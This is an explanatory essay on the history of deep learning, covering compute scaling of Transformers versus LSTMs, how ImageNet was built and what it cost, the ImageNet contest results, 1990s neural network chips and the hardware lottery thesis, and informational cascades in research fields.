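*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 techniques used in two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and adds up the computation in the experiments that introduced each one. The experiments for the *Transformer*, the design behind today's chatbots, took 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, 85 times as many as AlexNet's training.

A hundred PCs from 2002 could have performed about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations in a year. Of the 27 techniques on Barnett's list that took a substantial amount of computation, only one would have fitted within that total. The other nine techniques on the list took very little computation, but most of them are ways of spreading a model over many chips, so they would not have helped researchers who lacked the chips.

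The amounts of computation on Barnett's list overstate how much the discoveries required. Researchers tend to use the machines they have, and the amounts grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, much faster than chips got cheaper. With less computation available, researchers would have run smaller tests and stopped bad ones sooner. On the other hand, the list leaves out failed experiments that never reached a paper, and those may have used a lot of computation.

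### Would small machines have hidden the best ideas?

An idea might also be useless on a small machine and valuable on a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this for language models. An earlier analysis had estimated that better methods reduced the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed the improvements from a small modern Transformer one at a time and measured how much more computation it needed. Most of the improvements reduced computation by less than a factor of two.

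They then compared the Transformer with the *LSTM*, a type of recurrent network that was already available in 2012, at many different sizes. For both designs, the error $L$ in predicting text falls with the number of operations $C$ according to

$$L - 1.9 = A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where 1.9 is the part of the error that no model can remove. The exponent $\alpha$ is 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer, so the Transformer gains more from each additional operation. Suppose an LSTM trained with $C$ operations does as well as a Transformer trained with $C/f$. Setting the two errors equal gives

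$$f \propto C^{\,1 - 0.067/0.093} \approx C^{\,0.28}$$

Every tenfold increase in computation therefore multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 1.9.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to models trained with 1.3 × 10²² operations, which was the trend for notable models in 2023, though the largest models that year used far more. At that scale, they account for a 3,360-fold reduction in the computation needed. The switch to the Transformer contributes a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and amount of text 3.7, and everything else 2.6. The first two factors grow with scale, so for models trained with 10¹⁶ operations the total reduction could be as little as 20-fold.

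Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* criticizes this extrapolation for reaching about five powers of ten beyond the experiments. In Gundlach and colleagues' own check, changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter gave extrapolated totals from 485 to 35,860.

For the 1990s and early 2000s, the small end of the range matters more, and measurements are available there. To match a modern Transformer trained with 10¹⁵ operations, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as many. A PC from 2002 could have performed 10¹⁵ operations in 12 days. The Transformer's advantage was much smaller than at the scale of training in 2023, but a researcher who had thought of the design could have seen it on a desktop computer.

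Some ideas would have been harder to find on small computers. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues tested several known improvements on a small language model. The ones they had classed as dependent on large amounts of computation didn't help or made the model slightly worse, while the others helped at every size. The post *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* argues that the largest advances needed a lot of computation to develop. A commenter replied that researchers had first developed the three largest on a tiny scale. Both can be right, because an early version of an idea may work on a small machine when the refined one doesn't.

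When an idea's advantage grows with computation, fast hardware also reduces the number of researchers needed to discover it. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that in 2026 even a badly programmed Transformer would obviously beat an LSTM, so somebody would soon stumble on it. AlexNet fits this pattern quite well, since by 2012 one student with two graphics cards could produce a result that nobody could dismiss. In 1998 the advantage of convolutional networks was smaller, and finding it would have taken more people or better judgement.

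### Many people, one small model

A recent contest comes close to testing what extra attention from researchers can achieve when the problem stays small. Since 2024, volunteers have competed to train a language model the size of the smallest GPT-2, released in 2019, to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) estimates the total speedup at roughly 30-fold, almost all of it from doing fewer operations rather than using the chips better. Averaged over the years since GPT-2, that is a factor of about 1.6 a year.

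A large group of people can therefore make training much more efficient without ever training a large model. But the contest overstates what researchers could have done in the 1990s, because its "small" model still takes more computation to train than AlexNet did, and the competitors could borrow ideas from a huge field that was training much larger models. Some of their tricks probably work only at this size, as the contest's founder has acknowledged.

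A shortage of computing power may also change which methods researchers look for. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), recent methods may favour large models simply because researchers expected computing power to keep growing, and a lasting shortage might have led them to methods that make better use of small training runs. The SVM, which worked well with a few thousand examples, is arguably a product of such a search in the 1990s.

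Researchers can also work on the data instead of the model. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained language models that combined each year's model design from 2019 to 2025 with each year's text collection, using up to 10¹⁹ operations per model. At that limit, six years of better designs reduced the computation needed by a factor of 3.7, and six years of better text by a factor of 12. They suspect that the new designs were valuable mainly because they made much larger training runs possible, which an experiment of this size can't show.

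## Was the missing piece labelled data?

AlexNet learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs in ImageNet, a dataset released in 2009. When LeCun's group published its digit network in 1998, no public collection of photographs came close to that size. If networks for photographs needed a dataset like ImageNet, faster chips alone would not have produced AlexNet much before 2009.

### Building ImageNet

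As a doctoral student at Caltech, Fei-Fei Li had already built Caltech 101, a well-known dataset of about 9,000 images in 101 categories. She checked the images herself over a few months. According to Understanding AI, she learned from this work that vision programs did better with larger and more varied training sets. When she became a professor at Princeton in January 2007, she decided to build a dataset covering nearly every kind of object people recognize. One vision scientist had estimated that there were roughly 30,000 kinds.

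The categories came from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and arranges them in a hierarchy, so that "husky" comes under "working dog", which comes under "dog". Li's team kept about 22,000 nouns for countable things.

*ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) describes how the team collected pictures for each category by typing its names into several image search engines. Each engine returned at most a thousand pictures, so the team also tried longer phrases, such as "whippet dog" for "whippet", and translated the searches into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This gave an average of more than 10,000 candidates per category, but only about one in ten search results showed the right thing.

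People therefore had to look at every candidate. Li first planned to hire undergraduates, but she and her student Jia Deng worked out that this would take more than 18 years. The team later presented the calculation with 40,000 categories, 10,000 candidates in each and three people checking each one. At two pictures a second, that comes to 600 million seconds, or 19 years of continuous work.

Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone could pay strangers to do small tasks, cut the time to about two years. ImageNet (2017), a retrospective slide deck, counts 49,000 workers from 167 countries.

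Li remembers having enough money for three people to check each image. The 2009 paper describes a more flexible rule. For every category, at least ten people voted on each picture in a small sample, which showed how reliable a few votes were. Two votes in favour and none against meant a 97% chance that a picture really showed a cat, but only an 83% chance that it showed a Burmese cat. The program then collected votes on each remaining picture until the result was certain enough. When other people checked a sample of the finished categories, 99.7% of the images were correctly labelled.

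ImageNet was still growing when Li's team published it. It had 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories in the 2009 paper, over 10 million images by March 2010, when Li gave a talk at Carnegie Mellon University, and later more than 14 million. By comparison, the 2017 slides list 30,000 images for PASCAL VOC (the main contest dataset before ImageNet), 37,000 for LabelMe and 131,000 for SUN (released in 2010).

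### Three contests

The contest used 1,000 of the categories. A program could make five guesses for each test photograph, and its error rate was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) lists every entry.

| Year | Teams | Winner | Winner's method | Winner's error | Runner-up's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
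| 2010 | 11 | NEC and two universities | Hand-designed features and an SVM | 28.2% | 33.6% |
| 2011 | 4 | Xerox | Hand-designed features and SVMs | 25.8% | 31.0% |
| 2012 | 6 | Toronto | AlexNet | 16.4% | 26.2% |

The hand-designed features described small patches of the photograph, for instance by the directions of their edges. Summaries of all the patches then went into the SVM. From 2010 to 2011 the winning entry's error rate fell by less than a tenth. Li began to wonder whether ImageNet was too hard for the algorithms of the time.

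AlexNet's better-known error rate of 15.3% came from an entry that also used the rest of ImageNet, about 15 million images in all. The fair figure to compare with the runner-up's is 16.4%, which came from averaging the predictions of five networks trained only on the contest's photographs. A single network had an error rate of 18.2%, which would still have won easily.

The organizers changed some categories each year, and in 2012 they added many breeds of dog, so the rows are not strictly comparable. But Krizhevsky and his co-authors also ran their network on the 2010 test. Its error rate was 17.0%, compared with 28.2% for that year's winner and 25.7% for the best result published before theirs.

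Large datasets helped other methods too, once researchers had time to adapt. In 2010 Li's group tried four established methods, two of them based on SVMs, on 9 million images in 10,000 categories. The result was 6.4% correct with one guess, according to the slides of a talk by Li, published by Microsoft (2013). By 2012 another group had reached 21.9% on a similar set without a deep network, and AlexNet, with one layer added, reached 32.6%. So the old methods more than tripled their accuracy in two years, although the groups divided the images differently for training and testing.

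### Sixty million weights and too few pictures

A network with many weights and few training examples can fit those examples perfectly and still be useless on new ones, which is called *overfitting*. Suppose a network multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results, and its only training example has both inputs equal to 1 and a label of 1. The weights 0.5 and 0.5 fit perfectly, and so do 10 and −9. One example isn't enough to determine which pair is better, but for the inputs 1 and 0, the first pair gives 0.5 and the second gives 10.

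*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* makes a similar argument by counting bits of information. Choosing one of 1,000 labels takes about 10 bits, so 1.2 million labelled images supply about 12 million bits to determine 60 million weights. The same calculation for other cases shows how unusual AlexNet was.

| Network | Training set | Weights | Bits from labels per weight |
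|---|---|---|---|
| Digit network of 1998 | MNIST, 60,000 images | 60,000 | 3.3 |
| AlexNet | Contest set, 1.2 million images | 60 million | 0.2 |
| AlexNet | Caltech 101, about 9,000 images | 60 million | 0.001 |

Even with ImageNet, AlexNet had far fewer labelled examples per weight than the digit network. This ratio is only a rough guide, because a network can do well without enough labels to determine every weight. But AlexNet did overfit badly until its designers took two precautions.

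Krizhevsky and his co-authors used two main methods to reduce overfitting. One was dropout, which they applied to half the units in two of the large layers. The other was to train on altered copies of the photographs. Each photograph was 256 pixels square, and the program cut out a random square of 224 pixels each time, sometimes flipping it left to right. About 32 positions in each direction and two orientations give 32 × 32 × 2 = 2,048 versions of every photograph. They write that without these versions they would have had to use a much smaller network. They also varied the colours slightly, which reduced the single-guess error rate by another percentage point.

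Altered copies of a smaller dataset would have been a poor substitute for ImageNet. Making 2,048 versions of each image in Caltech 101 would have produced 18 million pictures, but a shifted photograph of one chair contains almost no information about what other chairs look like, and nobody in 2000 could turn a photograph of an armchair into one of a stool. Copies worked much better for Cireşan and colleagues' digits, because a distorted 3 looks like another person's 3.

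A smaller network would have needed less data, but probably not a hundred times less. EfficientNet-b0, with about five million weights, later matched AlexNet, but it trained on the same 1.2 million photographs. In experiments by LeCun's group with 30 photographs per category from Caltech 101, the best convolutional network only matched a popular SVM. The best evidence for the data explanation is that the two methods did equally well on small sets of photographs, while the network did far better on a large one.

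### Do breakthroughs follow datasets?

In 2016 the scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross argued more generally that datasets rather than algorithms might determine how fast AI progresses. His Edge essay *Datasets Over Algorithms* compares the ages of the main algorithm and the main dataset behind each of six famous advances.

| Advance | Age of algorithm | Age of dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 years | 3 years |
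| Deep Blue beats Kasparov at chess, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| IBM's Watson wins Jeopardy!, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet recognizes objects, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's program plays Atari games, 2015 | 23 | 2 |
| Average | 18 | 2.7 |

Much of this striking pattern comes from the choice of cases and dates. Wissner-Gross picked the "most publicized" advances, so the list contains no dataset that led to no advance. It also leaves out Switchboard, a set of telephone conversations recorded about twenty years before deep networks succeeded on it in 2011.

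The table also counts an algorithm's age from its earliest version, even though every system but Deep Blue used what the essay calls a variant. It counts a dataset's age from the version the system used. Watson's documents count as one year old because IBM had updated them the year before, but they came partly from Wikipedia, which opened in 2001. Counting from 2001 would raise the average age of the datasets from 2.7 years to 4.2. Dating GoogLeNet's algorithm from GoogLeNet's own design instead of the first convolutional network would cut its age from 25 years to zero.

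Some of the cases are themselves doubtful. The essay says the 1994 system recognised spontaneous speech at a human level, but the best systems still got about one word in seven wrong on broadcast news in 1998. Deep Blue's success depended at least as much on its special chess chips as on its collection of grandmaster games.

The biggest omission is hardware. When AlexNet was built, the convolutional network was 23 years old, the dataset was three years old and the model of graphics card was two years old. By the same test, graphics cards held AlexNet back even more than data did. But successful projects tend to use recent equipment and recent data, so the newness of an ingredient is weak evidence that its absence had delayed the project.

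Wissner-Gross presented this only as a hypothesis. The idea has lasted, and Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* makes a bolder claim about language models, crediting all four of their big breakthroughs to new sources of data. Wissner-Gross also argued in the 2016 essay that researchers got more attention, money and promotion for algorithms than for datasets. If that was true in the 1990s and 2000s, fashion partly explains the shortage of data.

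### Who wanted a larger dataset?

Li's story supports this. A few months into the project, a mentor told her that she had taken the idea much too far and that "the trick is to grow with your field". She writes that ImageNet strained her budget for two years. In 2009 CVPR accepted the paper but put it in a poster session, where authors stand beside a printed summary of their work with no guaranteed audience. "Pre-ImageNet, people did not believe in data," Li said later.

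The poster session is weak evidence, because most papers at CVPR are posters. Several groups did believe in data. *How Crowdsourcing Enabled Computer Vision* lists a dozen earlier collections, from household objects in 1996 to sign language in 2008, although most covered one narrow subject. In 2008 researchers at MIT and New York University published 80 million images from the web, each 32 pixels square, but nobody had checked the labels and at most a quarter were correct. Google, Intel, Microsoft and Yahoo all gave research grants to members of the ImageNet team. By 2011 two well-known vision researchers, Antonio Torralba and Alyosha Efros, had complained about the "excesses of the data revolution" in slides that the University of Washington used for a course.

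Li stood out because she wanted photographs that were numerous, checked and free to use. Others had come close. From 2004, an online game called ESP showed the same picture to two strangers, who scored when they typed the same word. Unpaid players labelled millions of images this way, but researchers could get only 60,000 of them. The players also preferred general words such as "bird" to precise ones such as "sparrow".

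Researchers also had a scientific reason to doubt that more pictures were the answer. Deng, Dong and colleagues tested a method that finds the most similar training images. It did better with all of ImageNet's mammals than with 100 pictures per category. But even with 100 pictures per category, and a detailed description of each picture, it beat a cruder method that compared thumbnails across the whole collection. A vision researcher could reasonably conclude that a month of work on better features would improve results more than a month of labelling.

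### The price of a million photographs in 2000

The estimate of 18 years was for all of ImageNet, and AlexNet's training set was less than a tenth of that. A training set that small may have been possible without Mechanical Turk.

If one candidate in ten was correct, people would have had to look at 12 million candidates to find 1.2 million good photographs. Checking each candidate three times would have taken 36 million decisions. At two decisions a second, a pace nobody could keep up for long, the work would have taken 5,000 hours and cost $50,000 at $10 an hour. At a more realistic two seconds per decision, it would have taken 20,000 hours, about a year's work for ten people, and cost $200,000.

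Prices on Mechanical Turk give a similar order of magnitude. Slides from 2008, hosted by Georgia Tech, put the cost of labelling 100,000 images on Mechanical Turk at $5,000. At that rate, checking each of 12 million candidate images once would cost $600,000. ImageNet probably paid less per image, because each worker answered yes or no for a whole set of pictures.

So in 2000, the labelling alone would have cost about as much as the PCs for one or two AlexNet training runs, or at most several. The amount of work would not have been outlandish either. LeCun's group had trained its check reader on 500,000 labelled characters in the 1990s, and DARPA had paid for hundreds of hours of transcribed speech.

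Finding the photographs would have been harder. In 2000 most people still used film, Google did not open its image search until 2001, and the photo-sharing site Flickr did not begin until 2004. A team could have sent students out with cameras, but at two minutes per photograph this would have taken 40,000 hours and another $400,000, and few students would have been able to photograph animals such as leopards. They could have covered 100 everyday objects for a tenth of the money, but nobody knows whether a network trained on 120,000 photographs would have beaten the SVMs by enough to change minds.

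By about 2005 these obstacles had mostly gone. The photographs were online, and Mechanical Turk opened that year. Someone who wanted the dataset as much as Li did could probably have finished it by 2007, two years before she did. The case that fashion prevented such a dataset is much weaker for 2000.

### From 2009 to 2012

In 2009, researchers had both the dataset and graphics cards they could program easily. A shortage of data therefore can't explain why another three years passed before a neural network won.

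Some of that time was unavoidable. The contest began only in 2010, and Krizhevsky needed about a year of experiments. Someone who had started in the autumn of 2009, when ImageNet already had 8.9 million images, might have been ready for the 2010 contest, or for the 2011 one if slower graphics cards with less memory had delayed the work. The most likely explanation for the remaining year or two is that hardly anyone tried.

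The researchers best placed to try knew, or could have known, about the contest. Ruslan Salakhutdinov, who had worked with Hinton on pretraining, was on an MIT team that entered in 2010 and had an error rate of 54.4%. LeCun could not persuade anyone in his laboratory to enter. The number of teams fell from eleven to four in the second year, so vision researchers in general were not eager to use the new data either.

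Russakovsky and colleagues record that 24 teams entered in 2013, the year after AlexNet, more than in the first three years together, and that the vast majority used convolutional networks. The winning error fell from 16.4% in 2012 to 11.7% in 2013 and 6.7% in 2014, though the training photographs did not change. Faster graphics cards account for some of the improvement, and the newcomers could start from AlexNet's published code. But in the two years before AlexNet, when only a handful of teams were refining older methods on a dataset of the same size, the lowest error apart from AlexNet's fell by just two percentage points.

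## Did the available hardware decide which idea won?

In the early 2000s, researchers could buy plenty of computing power, but nearly all of it came from processors designed to run instructions one after another. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that such hardware held neural networks back for decades. She uses *hardware lottery* to describe cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals.

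One of her examples is Charles Babbage, who designed a programmable mechanical computer in 1837. He never built it, partly because he couldn't get parts made precisely enough, and others had to rediscover his main ideas a century later. LeCun (2019) gives a similar example from neural networks in *Deep Learning Hardware*. Multiplication was so slow until the 1980s that researchers mostly used units with only two possible outputs, which need only addition. Backpropagation doesn't work with such units, and LeCun thinks this is one reason it caught on so late.

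Hooker's main example is the gap between the convolutional network of 1989 and its success in 2012. She says ordinary processors were "terribly ill-suited" to neural networks, and the field recovered by a fluke, when researchers started using chips made for video games. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two cores and four graphics cards.

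### One channel to memory

An ordinary processor fetches numbers from memory through a single channel. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. For one image, the processor must fetch every weight and use each in one multiplication, so it may spend most of its time waiting for memory.

Programmers can partly avoid this. If the processor handles 100 images together, the same million fetches are enough for 100 million multiplications. A convolutional network reuses its weights even within one image, so it needs fewer fetches for each multiplication.

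LeCun's group trained convolutional networks on workstations throughout the 1990s, although a single run could take weeks. Hooker therefore goes too far when she writes that training networks with several layers on ordinary processors "simply wasn't possible".

### Shortage, mismatch or neglect?

"The hardware wasn't ready" can mean three things, each of which leads to different predictions. There may have been a *shortage* of computing power of every kind. There may have been plenty of computing power but on the wrong kind of chip, a *mismatch*. Or suitable machines may have existed but suffered from *neglect*.

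| Explanation | Prediction for the 1990s | Prediction for the 2000s |
|---|---|---|
| Shortage | Even special machines are too slow for photographs | Networks improve gradually as all computers get cheaper |
| Mismatch | Special machines far outperform workstations, and their owners get much better results | Networks leap ahead once parallel chips are easy to use |
| Neglect | Good neural network chips are on sale, but few people buy them | Suitable chips sit in PCs for years before researchers try them |

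The 1990s are a good test, because many companies built chips for neural networks then. Computer Architecture Today, a blog about chip design, lists products from Intel, IBM, Siemens, Philips and Texas Instruments, among others.

### ANNA

LeCun's colleagues at Bell Labs designed the ANNA chip around 1991 to run convolutional networks. It stored each weight as one of 64 levels of electric charge and did 4,096 multiplications at once by adding up currents. LeCun recalls that it read a digit in about a millisecond, some 500 times faster than the best workstations.

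The chip's low-precision arithmetic did little harm. In *A Neurocomputer Board Based on the ANNA Neural Network Chip*, Sackinger, Boser and Jackel report that a digit network had an error rate of 4.9% at full precision and 5.3% on ANNA, which fell back to 4.9% after some retraining. But to get the error down to 1%, the retrained network had to leave 11.5% of digits to people, compared with 9.1% at full precision, a difference that would have mattered to a bank.

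ANNA shared its circuit board with a digital signal processor (DSP), a mass-produced chip for handling sound and other signals. The board ran networks 10 to 100 times faster than the DSP could alone. It would have been faster still if the DSP could have supplied data as quickly as ANNA could process it.

According to LeCun, the ANNA chip came close to commercial use, but the engineers chose software on DSPs instead. Within two years, chips that customers could rewire ran convolutional networks just as fast. ANNA would not have helped much with research anyway, because it ran networks that were already trained, and the DSP did any training on the board.

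### CNAPS

Adaptive Solutions, a company in Oregon, designed CNAPS for training as well. Each chip had 64 simple processors that all followed the same instruction. Each processor kept its share of the weights in its own small memory, so the processors didn't have to wait for a single shared channel. McCartor's *Back Propagation Implementation on the Adaptive Solutions CNAPS Neurocomputer Chip* used a simulator to estimate the speed of eight chips. The table compares this estimate with the speeds of other machines, including the Pentium 4 that Steinkraus and colleagues timed in 2005.

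| Published | Machine | Weight updates per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Sun 3 workstation | 34,000 |
| 1988 | Cray X-MP supercomputer | 50 million |
| 1989 | GF11, an experimental IBM machine | 901 million |
| 1990 | Connection Machine CM-2, 65,536 processors | 40 million |
| 1991 | Eight CNAPS chips (simulated) | 2,379 million |
| Mid-1990s | SPARCstation 20, a mid-range workstation | 4.2 million |
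| Mid-1990s | IBM RS/6000-590, a high-end workstation | 17 million |
| Mid-1990s | SPERT-II board | 79 million |
| 2005 | PC with a Pentium 4 and fast library | 156 million |

Hooker says most special machines of this period, including the Connection Machine, were designed for logic programming and poorly suited to neural networks. But Zhang, Mckenna and colleagues trained networks on the Connection Machine nearly as fast as a Cray could. Hooker also lists the Ring Array Processor, which its designers at Berkeley built specifically for neural networks. The GF11 was faster than both the Connection Machine and the Ring Array Processor, even though only 356 of its 566 processors were working when Witbrock and Zagha (1989) measured its speed.

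At six operations per update, training AlexNet takes about 7.8 × 10¹⁶ updates. Eight CNAPS chips would have needed just over a year, and the GF11 nearly three years. A CNAPS chip also had room for only 131,072 weights, so AlexNet's 60 million would have filled about 460 chips. In 1991, then, even the most suitable hardware was short of computing power for a network of AlexNet's size.

CNAPS was very fast on smaller networks, according to its maker. Tech Monitor, a trade news service, repeated the company's claim that a four-chip version could learn NETtalk, a standard test of pronouncing English text, in six seconds. The company said a Sun workstation took more than four hours. Mitsubishi Electric and Sharp were already using the design to recognize Japanese characters.

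Independent users of such machines were less impressed. In *Special-purpose digital hardware for neural networks* (1996), Ienne, Cornu and Kuhn tried a small problem on two neural network computers. Most training runs were slower than on a workstation or only moderately faster, and the software was not yet flexible enough for many researchers.

### SPERT

In 1991 a group at Berkeley wanted to know whether networks with several million weights would be useful. According to UC Berkeley's *Construction of a Connectionist Network Supercomputer* (1997), they could not find out with the computers on sale, so they designed their own. The result was SPERT-II, a board that plugged into a Sun workstation. The group made more than 50 and gave them to other researchers.

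The group first considered a chip that could only train networks. But a speech recognizer also has to prepare the sound and search for the best sentence. If the network takes 80% of the running time and a special chip makes that part 20 times faster, the whole program runs only about four times faster, because it still takes 0.2 + 0.8/20 = 0.24 of the original time. They therefore put an ordinary processor on the same chip as the parallel arithmetic units.

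*SPERT-II*, by Wawrzynek, Asanovic and colleagues, compares the SPERT-II board with carefully tuned code on two workstations. When training a speech network with 1.6 million weights, the board was 19 times as fast as the SPARCstation and 4.6 times as fast as the IBM. With 42,000 weights, it was only 8 and 3.3 times as fast. So there was a mismatch between workstations and neural networks, but it was much smaller than the advertised figures for neural chips suggest.

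A mismatch between neural networks and the available hardware does not seem to have been the main problem. The speech researchers at ICSI in Berkeley each had a board with the right kind of chip in their workstation, but in 1998 their networks still did much worse than a Gaussian mixture model. They had used the boards to widen a single hidden layer instead of adding more layers.

### Overtaken or unwanted?

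Ordinary processors probably overtook SPERT. If workstations became 1.5 times as fast each year, the high-end ones would have caught up in about four years and the mid-range ones in about seven. That estimate fits the Pentium 4, which was twice as fast as SPERT by 2005. The Berkeley group also saw some of its own ideas in MMX, the multimedia instructions that Intel added to its Pentium processors. The group also wrote a program that produced fast matrix multiplication code for ordinary workstations, which made special boards less necessary.

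Rückert and Merényi, in *Parallel Neural Hardware*, think that neural chips in general struggled to keep up. Small design teams had to use manufacturing processes one or two generations behind those of the big chip companies, and they couldn't get mass-production prices. Tech Monitor reported that Adaptive Solutions' chip manufacturer went out of business shortly before CNAPS was due to go on sale.

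CNAPS doesn't fit this explanation so well. If the simulator was right, a single CNAPS chip would have been almost twice as fast as a 2005 Pentium 4 on a network that fitted into its memory. If the design had become 1.5 times as fast each year, eight chips in 2000 could have done AlexNet's arithmetic in ten days, although they would have needed much more memory. A lack of customers and the awkward memory limit are therefore more plausible reasons for its disappearance.

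Slow manufacturing is also a poor excuse in the case of Intel's 80170 chip of 1989, since Intel had some of the best factories in the world. A PC Magazine columnist visited the developers and reported that the chip had "the company baffled", as quoted in The Chip Letter's *John C. Dvorak on Intel's First Neural Network Chip*.

The two causes are hard to separate because a chip company needs sales to pay for its next chip. With more customers, Adaptive Solutions could have paid for better manufacturing, and the faster chips might have brought in more customers. The main conference on neural network hardware, MicroNeuro, met seven times between 1990 and 1999, so engineers were still working on it a few years after machine learning researchers had started to leave neural networks.

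### Did ordinary processors favour SVMs?

A hardware lottery can explain why neural networks lost only if the available hardware suited a competing approach better. In Hooker's account that approach was symbolic AI, which suited the machines and programming languages of its time. But after 1995 neural networks lost researchers mainly to kernel methods, and it's not clear that ordinary processors suited kernel methods any better.

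Training an SVM also consists largely of multiplying and adding, and a parallel chip could compare many pairs of examples at once. When Bengio and LeCun trained both methods on cluttered pictures of toys, the convolutional network took about half as long as the SVM on an ordinary processor. Bengio and LeCun were hardly neutral, but if ordinary processors had held back neural networks more than SVMs, the network should have taken longer.

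SVMs succeeded partly because they worked well on small problems. The scarcity of computing power and data therefore explains their success better than the design of the processor does.

### The software barrier

Hooker makes a similar argument about programming languages. Until the mid-1990s, AI students were expected to learn LISP or Prolog, which were good for logic but cumbersome for neural networks. She considers Matlab, from 1992, the first language that clearly suited networks. In her account, the choice of software improved in 2002, when Lush and Torch appeared.

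LISP was a minor obstacle. LeCun and Bottou's 1987 software used its own dialect of LISP, in which users of the ANNA board could recognize a digit with a single line of code. But hardly anyone outside the company had the software. LeCun says it became freely available only in 2002, as Lush, when few people were still interested in neural networks.

For about fifteen years, most newcomers to neural networks had to write their own program before they could try an idea. SVMs were probably easier to start with, because training one is a standard optimization problem. LeCun thinks research in machine learning and vision was arguably limited to what people could easily write in Matlab. After 2012, Krizhevsky's team released their code, and within two years almost everyone in image recognition was using convolutional networks.

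In this 2019 paper, written for chip designers, LeCun lists four reasons for the decline of the 1990s: slow computers, few affordable large datasets, the effort of writing software, and institutions' reluctance to share it. He leaves out the preference for theory, which he had blamed in 2017. But extra researchers could have helped most with software, because a few programmers could write and share a good library without a chip factory.

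### Does fashion steer hardware?

One objection to Hooker is that chip companies follow research fashion too. Companies made neural network chips around 1990, after backpropagation became popular in 1986, and lost potential customers when researchers moved on from neural networks. If chip companies were following fashion, the lack of suitable hardware was partly a result of the field's choice.

Hooker accepts much of this. She writes that a new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so companies want a use that will last more than three years. Neural networks in the 1990s had no consumer market to justify that investment. She doesn't discuss how far researchers' own loss of interest kept the market small.

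"The Hardware Lottery" argues that the available hardware helps decide which research ideas succeed, and the graphics card is its best example. Gamers paid for the card's development, so the popularity of neural networks can't explain why it existed. Once CUDA made the cards easy to program in 2007, they sped up training by far more than SPERT, a 1990s processor built for neural networks, ever had. Neural networks won the ImageNet contest five years later. This is good evidence that hardware can change which idea wins. But the five-year delay also fits the explanation that researchers neglected neural networks, because only a few groups used the cards to train large ones in that time.

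### Today's chips

In a recent post for Computer Architecture Today, Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind argue that the hardware lottery may now favour neural networks. Current AI chips are extremely good at multiplying matrices, so researchers prefer methods built from matrix multiplication, and companies then design the next chips for those methods. The chips also suit methods that tolerate low-precision arithmetic. Most of the chips in the *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (2025) run trained models best with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers.

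Hooker's example of an idea that hardware may have held back is the *capsule network*, a 2017 design meant to cope better with rotated objects. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on graphics cards and other AI chips. Nobody knows whether it would have beaten convolutional networks on more suitable hardware.

Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg also give the opposing view, that deep learning won fairly because it kept improving with more computing power. They don't settle the matter, but they would like chips to become more flexible, as graphics cards did before AlexNet.

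To test whether a method won because it suited the available hardware, researchers can compare methods by operations instead of hours, since the number of operations doesn't depend on how well a method suits the chip. By this measure, the Transformer still beats the older LSTM, even in Gundlach and colleagues' small experiments. But researchers had spent years refining the Transformer on chips that suited it, and a method that runs badly on those chips may never be refined as much.

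## Why do research fields crowd onto one approach?

Researchers may keep refining one method because it runs well on their chips, or because everyone else is refining it. Economists and philosophers have built several models of how such crowds form. The models differ on why researchers stay in a crowd, and therefore on what would make them leave, so we can compare them with what happened between 1995 and 2012.

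### Following the people in front

In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch describe an *informational cascade*, in which people sensibly ignore their own evidence because the choices of those before them seem to outweigh it. Cascades form in their model without any desire to conform or any punishment for dissent.

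Suppose researchers choose one after another between kernel methods and neural networks, and neural networks are the better choice. Each researcher has run an experiment with a two-in-three chance of pointing to the better method. They can see what earlier researchers chose, but not their results. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced goes with their own experiment.

The first two researchers then follow their own experiments. If both choose kernels, the third researcher can infer that two experiments favoured kernels and has at most one result against them, so the third chooses kernels whatever their own experiment showed. The fourth researcher therefore learns nothing from the third's choice and is in the same position, as is everyone who comes later.

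| First two researchers | Probability | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose neural networks | 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 | Everyone chooses neural networks |
| Both choose kernels | 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 | Everyone chooses kernels |
| One chooses each | 4/9 | The evidence cancels out and the third starts afresh |

A correct cascade is four times as likely as a wrong one, so the field ends up wrong one time in five. If a hundred researchers shared their results and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than one time in a thousand. In the 1992 version, undecided people toss a coin instead of trusting their own evidence, which raises the chance of a wrong cascade to two in seven. Abhijit Banerjee published a similar model the same year, in which people choose from a range of options and only one gives any return.

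A slightly better-informed leader can make a field more likely to be wrong, according to *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review of this theory by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021). If the first researcher's experiment is right 70% of the time and everyone else's are right 67% of the time, everyone defers to the first. The whole field then relies on one experiment and is wrong 30% of the time. Overconfident people can help, because they act on their own evidence and so reveal it to others.

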